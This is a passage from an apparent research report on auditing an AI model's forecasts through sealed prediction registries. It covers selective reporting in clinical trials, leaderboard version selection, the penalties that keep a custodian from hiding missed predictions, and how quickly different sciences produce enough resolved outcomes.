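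The same problem arises with fewer envelopes. Bets 1 to 4 are four lists for the same year. Suppose that none of them reflects any skill and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the lists were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

With twenty lists, it would be 64%. Gracia's four lists come from successive versions of one program and probably share topics, so the true figure is likely between 5% and 19%.

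Gracia reduces the problem by stating now that claims about the detector's future performance rest on bets 5 and 6, so he can't cite bet 3 in 2029 if it is the only success. He doesn't say whether both bets have to pass. If one were enough, two independent lists with no skill would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one pass.

He also discloses the lists he withdrew. The first versions of bets 1 to 4 repeated some topics, so he replaced them, kept the old timestamps and recorded each withdrawal in a later manifest. He argues that this was legitimate because nobody else had seen the lists and the outcomes were years away. That is a good argument, since he couldn't have chosen between the lists by their results.

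But readers have to trust Gracia about how many lists there were. He dates the earliest withdrawn versions to 25 August 2026 in one place and to 31 August in another, and the manifests that might settle this are private. The manifest for bet 6 is number 54, and the preprint gives fingerprints for only three manifests. The others may contain only test results and corrections. Even if Gracia published every manifest, readers couldn't rule out other lists, because anyone can timestamp a file anonymously.

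A registry can't stop a custodian from sealing extra predictions in private, but it can make them useless by counting only entries on a single public, numbered list. The custodian must open every entry by a fixed date, and any entry that stays closed gets the worst possible score. The custodian must also say in advance which entry is the main test, because listing several versions publicly still gives the custodian several chances.

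A promise to publish is weaker than this rule. Gracia wrote and fingerprinted a plan to publish the results for lists of sixty topics, then withheld the numbers because they might reveal how the detector chooses its candidates. To his credit, he disclosed the change, but readers still don't have the results.

### Other sealed forecasts

*Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to forecast the next eruption of an underwater volcano about 500 kilometres off the coast of Oregon. The researchers already keep a public list of their sealed forecasts, which had twelve entries by 8 November 2026. Each version of the public document repeats the fingerprints of all earlier forecasts, so the researchers can't quietly drop one.

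They promise to open every forecast after the eruption, but only "at a later date" if the forecasts prove wrong. They also plan to open the forecasts before deciding what counts as a success. With twelve forecasts of the same eruption, at least one could easily be close by luck. Gracia's bets have the opposite weakness, because he fixed the rule for success but keeps the full list of sealed files private.

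The volcano project copies the Financial Bubble Experiment, whose organisers did open their forecasts. Sornette and colleagues promised to reveal all of them and said they were running no similar experiment elsewhere. In the first round, they judged that two of the four bubbles had ended within the forecast period. A third had ended just before they made the forecast, and the fourth hadn't clearly ended.

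For the third round of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) listed 27 assets in one sealed document, so they couldn't reveal only the successes. They opened it on the promised date and gave at least three of its 25 timing forecasts the lowest mark. But their marks were "somewhat subjective" because they had never defined success precisely.

A third party can also open predictions automatically. In *Sealed Predictions*, George describes a web app whose server stores an encrypted copy of each claim and publishes it on a date set in advance. Users can't delete claims, so they can't hide the ones that turn out wrong. George admits that he could decrypt claims early, so a custodian with dangerous predictions would need a more secure third party. Someone would also have to stop the custodian from opening several accounts. Gracia plans to have a third party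 run his future bets or hold the sealed material.

### Sealing after the frozen date

Gracia sealed bets 1 to 4 fourteen months after their frozen date and bet 5 more than fifteen months after it. The rule for these bets compares 2028 with 2024, so about 21 of the 48 months after 2024 had passed when he sealed bet 5. Anyone who looked at the papers from those months could have picked topics that were already growing fast, and that list would probably beat a random choice from the candidates without predicting much.

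Gracia says the program reads nothing dated after June 2025, but outsiders can't check this. He acknowledges that its copy of PubMed dates from 2026, that he prepared one of its inputs after the frozen date, and that he had seen the earlier lists. When he ran the program again with newer files, it chose the same twenty topics for 2025 but put eight in different positions. Later changes to the database therefore had only a small effect in that case, but later information could still have entered in other ways.

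The delay for bet 6 was just over three months. Some of that was hard to avoid because PubMed takes time to add papers. After three months, it held about 98% of the papers it now lists for June 2025. Bet 6 is therefore the cleaner test, even though its result comes a year later.

An auditor should treat the sealing date as the start of the prediction and let the baseline use everything public by then. For bet 5, someone could rank topics by their growth up to 7 October 2026 and, in 2029, compare the top twenty with Gracia's list. If the detector beat random candidates but not this ranking, its success could have come from information about 2025 and 2026.

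## Clinical trial registries and selective reporting

Gracia could withhold the results for his sixty-topic lists because he had only promised to publish them. In medicine, the law requires researchers to publish their results, but many still don't. Clinical trial registries are the largest test so far of whether registering a study in advance stops people from reporting only the results they like. A trial's entry describes what the researchers will do and which outcomes they will measure, but it doesn't give a probability. The most important of these outcomes is the primary outcome, which is the main test of whether the treatment worked.

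### What US law requires

*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website, listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024. The law does not require reporting for most of them. A 2007 act and its regulations cover trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but exempt the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, researchers must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of its primary completion date, roughly when they finish measuring the primary outcome. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) adds that the duty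 applies to good and bad results alike, even if the product never reaches the market.

The FDA can send a warning called a pre-notice, follow it with a formal notice, and seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader (2026). It rarely goes beyond the pre-notice. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, count 232 pre-notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021. After a petition, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused the petitioners' request for fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

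On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to fall under the law and were past their deadline. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA didn't say which years it examined. According to Citeline's *The FDA and trial results*, some reminders seem to have gone to researchers with a valid reason for delay. Other studies have found similar gaps. Of 544 registered malaria trials in *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, 30% had not reported results in any form. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health face a broader reporting rule, but *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data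 elements from clinical protocols* notes that only about half posted results on time between 2019 and 2022.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, whose blog covers FDA law, say results usually go unreported because of missed deadlines, staff turnover or sponsors that no longer exist. The cause matters because hiding failures biases the record, while results missing at random only make it smaller. Outsiders can rarely tell which has happened, so a registry for a restricted model needs a rule for missing entries that doesn't require proof of motive.

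### Switched outcomes

Researchers can also publish a trial but change what it reports. Suppose a trial's registered primary outcome is deaths within a year, and the treatment makes no difference to deaths but reduces hospital visits. A paper that presents hospital visits as the main result will make the treatment look successful.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against their protocols or, if no protocol was public, their registry entries. ClinicalTrials.gov lets researchers amend an entry but keeps the old versions, so the team could see what the researchers had planned before the trial began. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

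Even by that lenient standard, 58 of the trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, about five per trial, without labeling them as new.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 80% of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days. All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that the papers did not meet.

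That study covered only five journals over six weeks, but later studies have found the same problem elsewhere. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 registered trials in gastroenterology and liver journals. In 32 of the 76, the researchers had changed when they assessed the outcome. A custodian could similarly choose the dates on which its model's record begins and ends.

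Not every switch is an attempt to mislead. A 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found eight studies that had checked how switching affected the results. Switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes the researchers had measured.

### What improved after registration became compulsory

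*Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

The best evidence on selective reporting comes from drugs that the FDA approved. Companies seeking approval must give the FDA the results of all their later-stage trials, so researchers can compare the results published in journals with the full set. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* cites the earlier finding that the published trials of 12 antidepressants approved between 1986 and 2004 made the drugs look more effective than the FDA's files did.

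*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* made a similar comparison for psychiatric and neurological drugs approved between 2005 and 2014. Researchers registered 64% of the trials from before the 2007 act and posted results for 10%. For later trials, both figures were 100%. Positive trials from before the act were about one and a half times as likely as other trials to appear in a journal, but this difference disappeared among later trials.

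That is a large improvement, but it was measured only for approved drugs. Companies have less reason to finish the paperwork for a drug they have abandoned, which may be why the FDA's figure for all covered trials is much worse.

Registration may also have changed what trials find. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. One possible explanation is that researchers had previously chosen their primary outcome after seeing the data. But ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, which made it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

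### Private preregistration in psychology

Psychologists took up preregistration in the 2010s without a law to enforce it. AsPredicted, a popular site, keeps a preregistration private unless its authors choose to publish it. The Open Science Framework lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years, then makes it public.

Keeping a preregistration private stops rivals from copying the idea. But if it can stay private forever, a researcher can preregister ten studies and mention only the one that worked, just as a forecaster can seal several lists of predictions and open only the best one.

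Public plans don't guarantee much either. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 preregistered studies from articles in the journal *Psychological Science* that carried a preregistration badge. Of these, 25 departed from their plans, and only one of those 25 disclosed all its departures. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) found that preregistered studies were about as likely as other studies to report positive results, though they tended to have larger samples.

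*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of papers supported their first hypothesis when the journal had agreed to publish before anyone had data, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for this format, which would explain some of the gap. But the gap suggests that a commitment to publish every result does more to prevent selective reporting than a dated plan does, and a registry of predictions should be built around that commitment.

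### How one missing prediction in eight hides overconfidence

Suppose a custodian seals 500 predictions, each with a probability of 80%, and 350 come true. The model is overconfident, because only 70% of the events happened. If the custodian leaves out 62 of the 150 misses, the public record will show 350 successes in 438 predictions, or 79.9%, and the model will look almost perfectly calibrated.

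In general, let p be the stated probability, h the true success rate and N the number of predictions. The custodian needs to remove x misses so that:

hN / (N − x) = p

x / N = 1 − h/p

Here that is 1 − 0.7/0.8, or one in eight. If a registry's completeness only matched the FDA's figure for trials, the custodian could leave out 148 of the 500 predictions and report 350 successes in the remaining 352, or 99.4%.

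The remedy is to count every missing entry against the custodian. If it sealed N predictions and opened r, of which s came true, the real success rate must lie between these limits:

Lowest: s / N

Highest: (s + N − r) / N

With 62 entries missing, the limits are 70% and 82.4%. The auditor uses the lower one, which is exactly right in this case, so the custodian gains nothing by hiding its misses. If an honest custodian with a calibrated model accidentally loses the keys to five of the 500 entries, its score will fall by about one percentage point at most.

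The penalty for a missing answer must be severe enough that a custodian can't gain by withholding a bad prediction. ForecastBench fills a missing answer with 50%, which is reasonable when entrants must decide before the outcome whether to answer. A custodian who could decide afterwards could improve its score by withholding an 80% forecast for an event that didn't happen, since this would reduce the Brier score for that question from 0.64 to 0.25.

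| Treatment of the 62 hidden misses | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Custodian opens them | 0.220 |
| Registry ignores them | 0.161 |
| Registry scores each as a 50% forecast | 0.172 |
| Registry gives each the maximum penalty of 1 | 0.265 |

Only the last rule makes hiding predictions worse than opening them. A registry that uses the log score has to cap the penalty, because one lost key would otherwise make it infinite. It should also forbid predictions extreme enough to exceed the cap when opened, so that no one can reduce a penalty by hiding a prediction.

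Missing entries matter more when the stated probabilities are very small. If the guardrail puts the risk of harm at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100, about 100 of every 10,000 cases will end in harm. A custodian that hides 99 of those 100 cases, just under 1% of its entries, will make the stated risk look accurate. Auditors therefore can't test such a claim with a registry that allows even 1% of entries to be missing.

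These penalties should apply only to entries the custodian controls. When a laboratory the custodian doesn't own fails to report an outcome, the auditor should publish the range of possible scores instead of applying a penalty.

### Private versions on a chatbot leaderboard

A custodian can also select among versions of its model. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The organisers use the votes to score each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test several unreleased versions privately, and that only the released version's score became public. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has an interest in the outcome because its own models are on Chatbot Arena.

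Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much a developer could gain by luck alone. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise. The intervals extended about 20 points either side of each score, which implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average.

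LMArena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each produces a gain of about 11 points. This is compatible with the calculation above because more votes reduce the noise. LMArena also had good reason to reject the much larger gain that Singh and colleagues found in a simulation, which they put at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers argue that the simulated result depends entirely on how much the versions vary, and that a benchmark should help developers find a version that really is better.

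The organisers' strongest point is that the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the lucky part of the model's score fades. But a registry can't collect new outcomes for a prediction that has already resolved. If a custodian uses registered scores to choose among versions, the chosen version should start a new record that counts only predictions made after the choice.

Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows developers to test several versions of a model and receive the results privately. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with the problem of a version scoring well in private testing by luck, but Arena has not adopted the main recommendation of Singh and colleagues, to publish every score permanently. The programmer Simon Willison objected that hiding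 the other scores also hides how well a company is doing at building models.

The version on the leaderboard may also differ from the one that users get. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Under the 2026 policy, a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The organisers can check this later by using the released model. Outsiders could not do that with a restricted model, so a written promise would be much weaker evidence.

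### Eighteen forecasts from a ledger of 1,963

Forecast Registry is a project to get insurance regulators to accept a record of sealed predictions as evidence that a catastrophe model is reliable. Its home page, *The calibration credential for catastrophe pricing*, advertises a Brier score of 0.0399 from 18 forecasts, but the ledger behind it has 1,963 entries.

Most of the other forecasts can't be scored yet, so the selection is less extreme than it looks. Forecast Registry's *An audit-defensible calibration credential under NAIC Bulletin 30* reports that only 82 forecasts had resolved by June 2026. The fair comparison is therefore 18 out of 82. The page that gives the figure also discloses the main rule for choosing the 18, which is that the headline counts only forecasts below 30% or above 70%.

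Choosing which forecasts to score by their stated probability alone doesn't bias a calibration test, but leaving out forecasts near 50% lowers the Brier score. If a calibrated forecaster's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, its expected score is 0.167 overall but 0.12 under the headline rule, even though its skill is the same. Forecast Registry compares its score of 0.0399 with typical scores for election forecasters and superforecasters, but they answered different questions, and their scores may include forecasts near 50%.

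The 18 forecasts are also too few to show much. Eighteen correct forecasts, each made at 80%, would score 0.04, almost exactly the advertised figure. If the other 64 resolved forecasts had averaged 0.25, the score for all 82 would be 0.20. The 0.25 is only an illustration, but a reader of the headline can't rule it out.

Forecast Registry's only score for a particular type of catastrophe comes from 20 retrospective records of Atlantic hurricane forecasts. They scored 0.2002, which the registry describes as about 20% better than climatology. That implies climatology scored about 0.25, the same as stating 50% every time. Addie Conner founded both the registry and the forecaster whose record it advertises, so the registry is not yet the neutral body it claims to be.

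### Closing each route

A custodian can select at five points, and the evidence for the remedies is uneven.

| What the custodian could select | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to enter | An independent question setter chooses them | CASP has done this for sixteen rounds, and DeepMind accepted it for AlphaFold2 |
| Predictions to reveal | A numbered public list, a fixed opening date and the maximum penalty for closed entries | Results posting for trials behind approved drugs rose from 10% to 100% when the law required it; the penalty itself seems untested |
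| Model version | An outside body runs a fixed copy | California's earthquake centre did this for daily forecasts over eleven years |
| Date range | Fix the first and last dates in advance | ECMWF ranks teams over set 13-week periods; in New Zealand, one earthquake model's advantage vanished in the next five years |
| Subgroup in the headline | Name one main measure in advance and publish the score for all entries beside it | Fewer heart trials found benefits after 2000, but Goldacre and colleagues found that many papers still switched outcomes |

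Someone also has to check that the custodian followed the plan. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours for each trial because they had to compare documents by hand. A registry can avoid most of this work by storing predictions in a standard format and calculating the main score itself.

AI developers rarely fix their criteria in advance in a way that outsiders can check. An application on the funding site Manifund describes a tool that timestamps the pass mark and the test data before an AI evaluation begins. The applicant read 29 case studies from a Singapore government testing programme and could work out the rule for passing in only three. The applicant is asking for money to solve this problem, so someone independent should check the count. The applicant also gave an example of how to handle a change of plan, by leaving a dated correction on the page when the project moved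 the deadline for its own test of success from December 2026 to February 2027.

Voided questions need the same openness, since a resolver could discard a model's misses as badly worded. World Monitor, which publishes AI forecasts of world events, reports that it voided 92 of its first 124 resolved entries because their criteria were too vague. Publishing that number is good practice, but readers can infer little about the whole list from the score for the other 32. A registry should have someone who hasn't seen the predictions decide which questions to void, and should test the wording before the custodian seals anything.

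## Which sciences produce results fast enough

Even a complete and honestly kept registry is of little use if the outcomes arrive after the custodian has replaced the model. How soon they arrive depends mainly on the science. A reasonable target is 350 independent resolved predictions, roughly the number an auditor needs to show that a model beats a baseline by 0.02 on the Brier score.

### How long each field takes to yield 350 outcomes

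The time needed is roughly the delay between a prediction and its outcome, plus 350 divided by the number of independent questions available each year.

Weather is fast. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, counts 26,911 weather contracts on Kalshi, a US prediction market, from July 2021 to December 2025. That is about 6,000 a year, but many of them depend on the same day's weather in the same city. If a tenth are independent (an assumption), then:

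26,911 / 4.5 years / 10 ≈ 600 a year

350 / 600 ≈ 0.58 years, or 7 months

An auditor can go faster by writing new questions. One a week about each of 50 distant cities would supply 350 questions in seven weeks.

Social science is slower. Vivalt's 862 questions came from only 21 economics papers, or about 41 per paper. If outcomes within a paper have a correlation of 0.2 (also assumed), the formula for effective sample size gives:

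862 / (1 + 40 × 0.2) ≈ 96

350 / 96 ≈ 3.6 years

This treats the 21 papers as a year's supply, though a registry could also use some of the papers that Vivalt had to exclude.

Large earthquakes are very slow. New Zealand had 49 mainshocks of magnitude 4.95 or more in ten years, so:

350 / 4.9 ≈ 71 years

Most earthquakes of that size do little damage, so the destructive ones would take far longer.

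The table applies the same method to other fields. Entries marked "est." are rough estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. For AI evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, the baseline follows Chan's suggestion in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* to compare a developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

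| Field | Typical delay | Independent questions a year | Who supplies them | Baseline | Time to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Up to 5 weeks (ECMWF) | 600 (est., from Le) | Weather services | Good: climatology | 7–8 months (est.) |
| Epidemics | A few weeks (FluSight) | 140 (est.) | Hospitals and health agencies | Fair: latest figure carried forward | 2–3 years (est.) |
| Protein structures | 4–7 months (CASP) | 41 (CASP) | Laboratories with unpublished structures | Good: AlphaFold 3 | 8 years |
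| Laboratory assays | Days to weeks (est.) | 1,000 or more (est.) | Universities and companies | Weak: success rate of similar assays | Under 6 months (est.) |
| Materials synthesis | Weeks (est.) | 100–500 (est.) | Chemistry laboratories | Fair: calculated stability | 9 months to 4 years (est.) |
| Social-science experiments | Months to years (est.) | 96 (est., from Vivalt) | Economists and psychologists | Fair: average effect in other papers | 4–6 years (est.) |
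| AI evaluation results | Hours to days (est.) | 1,000 or more (est.) | Developers and outside testers | Fair: people with basic facts (Chan) | Under 5 months (est.) |
| Clinical trials | 2–5 years (est.), plus up to 1 year to report (US law) | 1,000 or more (est.) | Drug companies and universities | Fair: past success rates | 3–6 years (est.) |
| Large earthquakes | Up to 5 years (CSEP) | 5 (New Zealand centre) | Monitoring agencies | Good: maps of past earthquakes | 71 years or more |
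| Particle physics | Months to years (est.) | 30–100 (est.) | Large collaborations, such as those at CERN | Very good: the Standard Model | 4–14 years (est.) |
| Open mathematical problems | Years, or never (est.) | 10–50 (est.) | Mathematicians | None | 7–35 years or more (est.) |

The epidemic figure is based on one question a week about each of 50 US states during a 30-week flu season, or 1,500 questions. But the states' outbreaks rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.2 among states in the same week, the 1,500 questions provide about as much information as 140 independent ones.

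Large screens using laboratory assays can supply thousands of questions. Igoe and colleagues, for example, assembled 96,000 hypotheses from existing data. The answers to those already exist, so a registry would need new screens.

The bottleneck differs between fields. A custodian could seal predictions about 350 new clinical trials in a few months, but would then wait years for the results. Protein structures arrive within months, but CASP has only about 81 targets per round, so a model that first entered in 2026 would not pass 350 until its fifth round, in 2034. CASP also says that its focus on harder structures has made good targets more difficult to obtain.

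In particle physics, most measurements agree with the Standard Model, the established theory of particles, so an AI predictor could score very well by copying the theory's predictions. A mathematical problem may stay open forever, so questions about it need a deadline, as in "Will a proof appear by the end of 2028?" Most answers will then be no, and a forecaster who always gives a probability of 2% will also score well.

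### Most model versions retire sooner

The table below shows the time from release to retirement for some recent public models. GPT-5.3 Chat's retirement date and the release dates of the OpenAI models come from endoflife.date, a community-edited site. The other retirement dates come from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Version | Released | Retired from the developer's API | Life |
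|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 3 March 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 (planned) | 12 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 1 April 2027 (planned) | 14 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (planned) | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |

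Many users lose access to a version earlier than this. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, although developers could still use it. GitHub (2026) planned to remove Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September. Companies also release a newer version long before they retire the old one. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol 75 days after GPT-5.6 Sol.

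A model version could build a full record within 14 months in weather, laboratory assays or AI evaluations, and perhaps in materials synthesis. In the other fields, it would probably be retired first. Its sealed predictions would still resolve, so the audit could finish, but the result would describe a model that few people use.

The custodian of a restricted model could promise to keep the audited version in service until enough outcomes arrive, which would suit a field that needs two or three years. Users would then have to work with an older model, or the custodian would have to run two. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, but it has committed to preserving the retired models' weights. This would at least let an auditor put new questions to the old version.

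### Can a successor inherit the record?

Both companies tell customers to test a replacement model before switching. OpenAI suggests running representative requests through the old and new models and comparing the outputs. A custodian that asked the public to credit a new version with the old version's record would be asking for more trust than these companies ask of their customers.

A newer model is usually more capable, but it isn't always better calibrated. In Vivalt's tests, GPT-6 Astra's intervals were better calibrated than GPT-5.1's, so GPT-5.1's record would have understated its successor's calibration. But *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable language models did worse on some forecasts from raw numbers. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the trend for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. The models correctly identified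 the hyperinflation in 46 of 48 checks but didn't reliably use that information in their forecasts.

An auditor can limit how much two versions' scores could differ without waiting for outcomes. Both versions answer the same unresolved questions. Let p be the old version's probability for a question, s the successor's, and X the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The difference between their squared errors is:

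(s − X)² − (p − X)² = (s − p)(s + p − 2X)

The second bracket always lies between −2 and 2, so the two Brier scores can't differ by more than twice the average gap between the stated probabilities.

If the gap averages half a percentage point, the scores can't differ by more than 0.01, and the auditor could reasonably let the record carry over after a minor update. If it averages five points, the limit is 0.10, which is too loose to be useful, and the successor should start a new record. The old record can serve as a baseline for the new one.

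This check works only for the kinds of question the auditor asks. It also misses important changes in very small probabilities. If the original predictor puts a risk of harm at 1 in 100 and its successor puts it at 1 in 10,000, the two predictions differ by less than one percentage point.

### Does a good record carry over to other subjects?

Most of a restricted model's record will come from quick and ordinary questions. People can often answer those in other ways, so they will most want the model's help with slow, novel or dangerous ones.

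A single overall score can hide a difference in accuracy between quick and slow questions. Suppose a model makes 350 predictions with 90% confidence, and 5% of them are about slow questions. If the model is right 90% of the time on the quick questions but only 60% of the time on the slow ones, its overall accuracy is 88.5%. That is 1.5 percentage points below 90%, which is within the standard error of 1.6 points for 350 predictions, so the auditor would have no reason to suspect a problem.

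Prediction markets show how much calibration can vary by subject. On Kalshi, according to Le, events priced at 75% happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. Someone who learned how far to trust prices in one subject would misjudge them badly in the other. A market price combines many people's bets, though, so it may not behave like one forecaster's probability.

AI models' forecasting accuracy also varies by subject. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets, 30 in each of five subjects. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 29% better than the market's on sports but 15% worse on science and technology, where none of the ten models beat the market. These figures are only suggestive because the samples are small and there are no confidence intervals.

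There is some evidence that calibration carries over to untrained subjects better than discrimination does. Igoe and colleagues found this pattern when they left a biological subject out of a model's training. A version that hadn't trained on drug experiments kept 70% of the full model's Brier performance on them, but the loss was much larger in human genetics.

People showed a similar pattern in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they did the same for changes to national borders.

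| Forecasters | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists, on nuclear weapons | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Others, on nuclear weapons | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Border specialists, on borders | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.097 |
| Others, on borders | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.092 |

Calibration was about equally good in all four cases. Specialist knowledge doubled discrimination on questions about nuclear weapons but didn't help with those about borders. The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The events were also rare, and 65% of the answers were zero, which makes it easier to get a low calibration error. Still, both studies suggest that an auditor should worry more about a model losing its ability to tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones than about its calibration.

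Locking predictions in advance doesn't remove the advantage a model gets from training on similar data. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) studied models that forecast series of numbers, such as electricity use. Testing on later data ensures that a model hasn't seen the answers, but it may have trained on many similar series. This familiarity affected the results enough to change the order of a leaderboard. Every pretrained model's 80% intervals also contained fewer than 80% of outcomes, with shortfalls of up to 9 percentage points. A registry should therefore include some subjects that were rare in the model's training data. The custodian would have to identify these subjects.

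### Does it carry over to longer horizons?

Le measured how calibration changes as an event approaches by fitting this equation, where p is the market price and P is the actual frequency:

ln[P/(1−P)] = a + b × ln[p/(1−p)]

If a is close to zero, b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and b below 1 means that they are too extreme. For weather contracts, b was 0.69 in the last hour and 1.37 more than a month ahead. Ignoring a, a price of 70% therefore corresponded to a probability of about 64% in the last hour and 76% more than a month ahead. If a custodian learned from short-range questions to move its probabilities towards 50%, the same adjustment would make its long-range probabilities worse. Le estimates that about half of the variation in b across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise, so the exact figures are uncertain.

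In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, the Brier score worsened by about 0.002 for each extra year ahead that people forecast on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders, which adds about 0.04 and 0.10 between 5 and 25 years. Part of this increase comes from the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula, not from worse judgement, because more borders change in 25 years than in five.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon in 743 predictions about its own grants. But its staff chose the questions, and they may have made long-range predictions only when they felt confident. Only 13% of the organisation's predictions had a time horizon of four years or more. In March 2022, it had not yet scored another 602 predictions that were due.

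Technology forecasts become less accurate over longer periods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a 2013 finding that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so longer forecasts did worse even though they were allowed larger errors, such as six years for a 20-year forecast. These results measure accuracy, not calibration, because a forecaster who gave the long-range predictions a 14% chance would have been well calibrated.

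Older records rarely show whether forecasters who are well calibrated at short range are also well calibrated at long range. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) listed the link as a question for research, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still warns that forecasters may be well calibrated only at short range. A registry should report scores separately for each horizon and make no claim about horizons longer than any it has tested.

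### Using intermediate outcomes

An auditor who can't wait for the final result can score a prediction about something that happens sooner. In a five-year heart trial, for example, the model could also predict whether the drug will lower a blood marker within three months. This takes little extra work if the researchers are already measuring the marker.

The weakness is that the early result tests only part of the prediction. Suppose a model gives the drug a 60% chance of lowering the marker. It gives a 50% chance of preventing heart attacks if the marker falls and 10% if it doesn't. Its overall probability of success is:

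0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%

A second model gives the same probability that the marker will fall, but an 80% chance of success if it does, which makes its overall probability of success 52%. The marker results can't show which model is right, because the models differ only in the chance of success once the marker result is known.

Findings by Tetlock and colleagues give some support for using early results anyway. Accuracy fell faster over time on borders, where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts, than on nuclear weapons, where they did. But the comparison covers only two subjects.

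### Sampling questions by difficulty

A question setter can also include a larger share of difficult questions than would arise naturally, then weight the scores to match the model's intended use. Lee and colleagues measured difficulty by how close the market price was to 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 30% better than the market's on the most difficult questions but 69% worse on the easiest, where the price was near 0% or 100%. The mix of questions could therefore determine whether the model appeared to beat the market.

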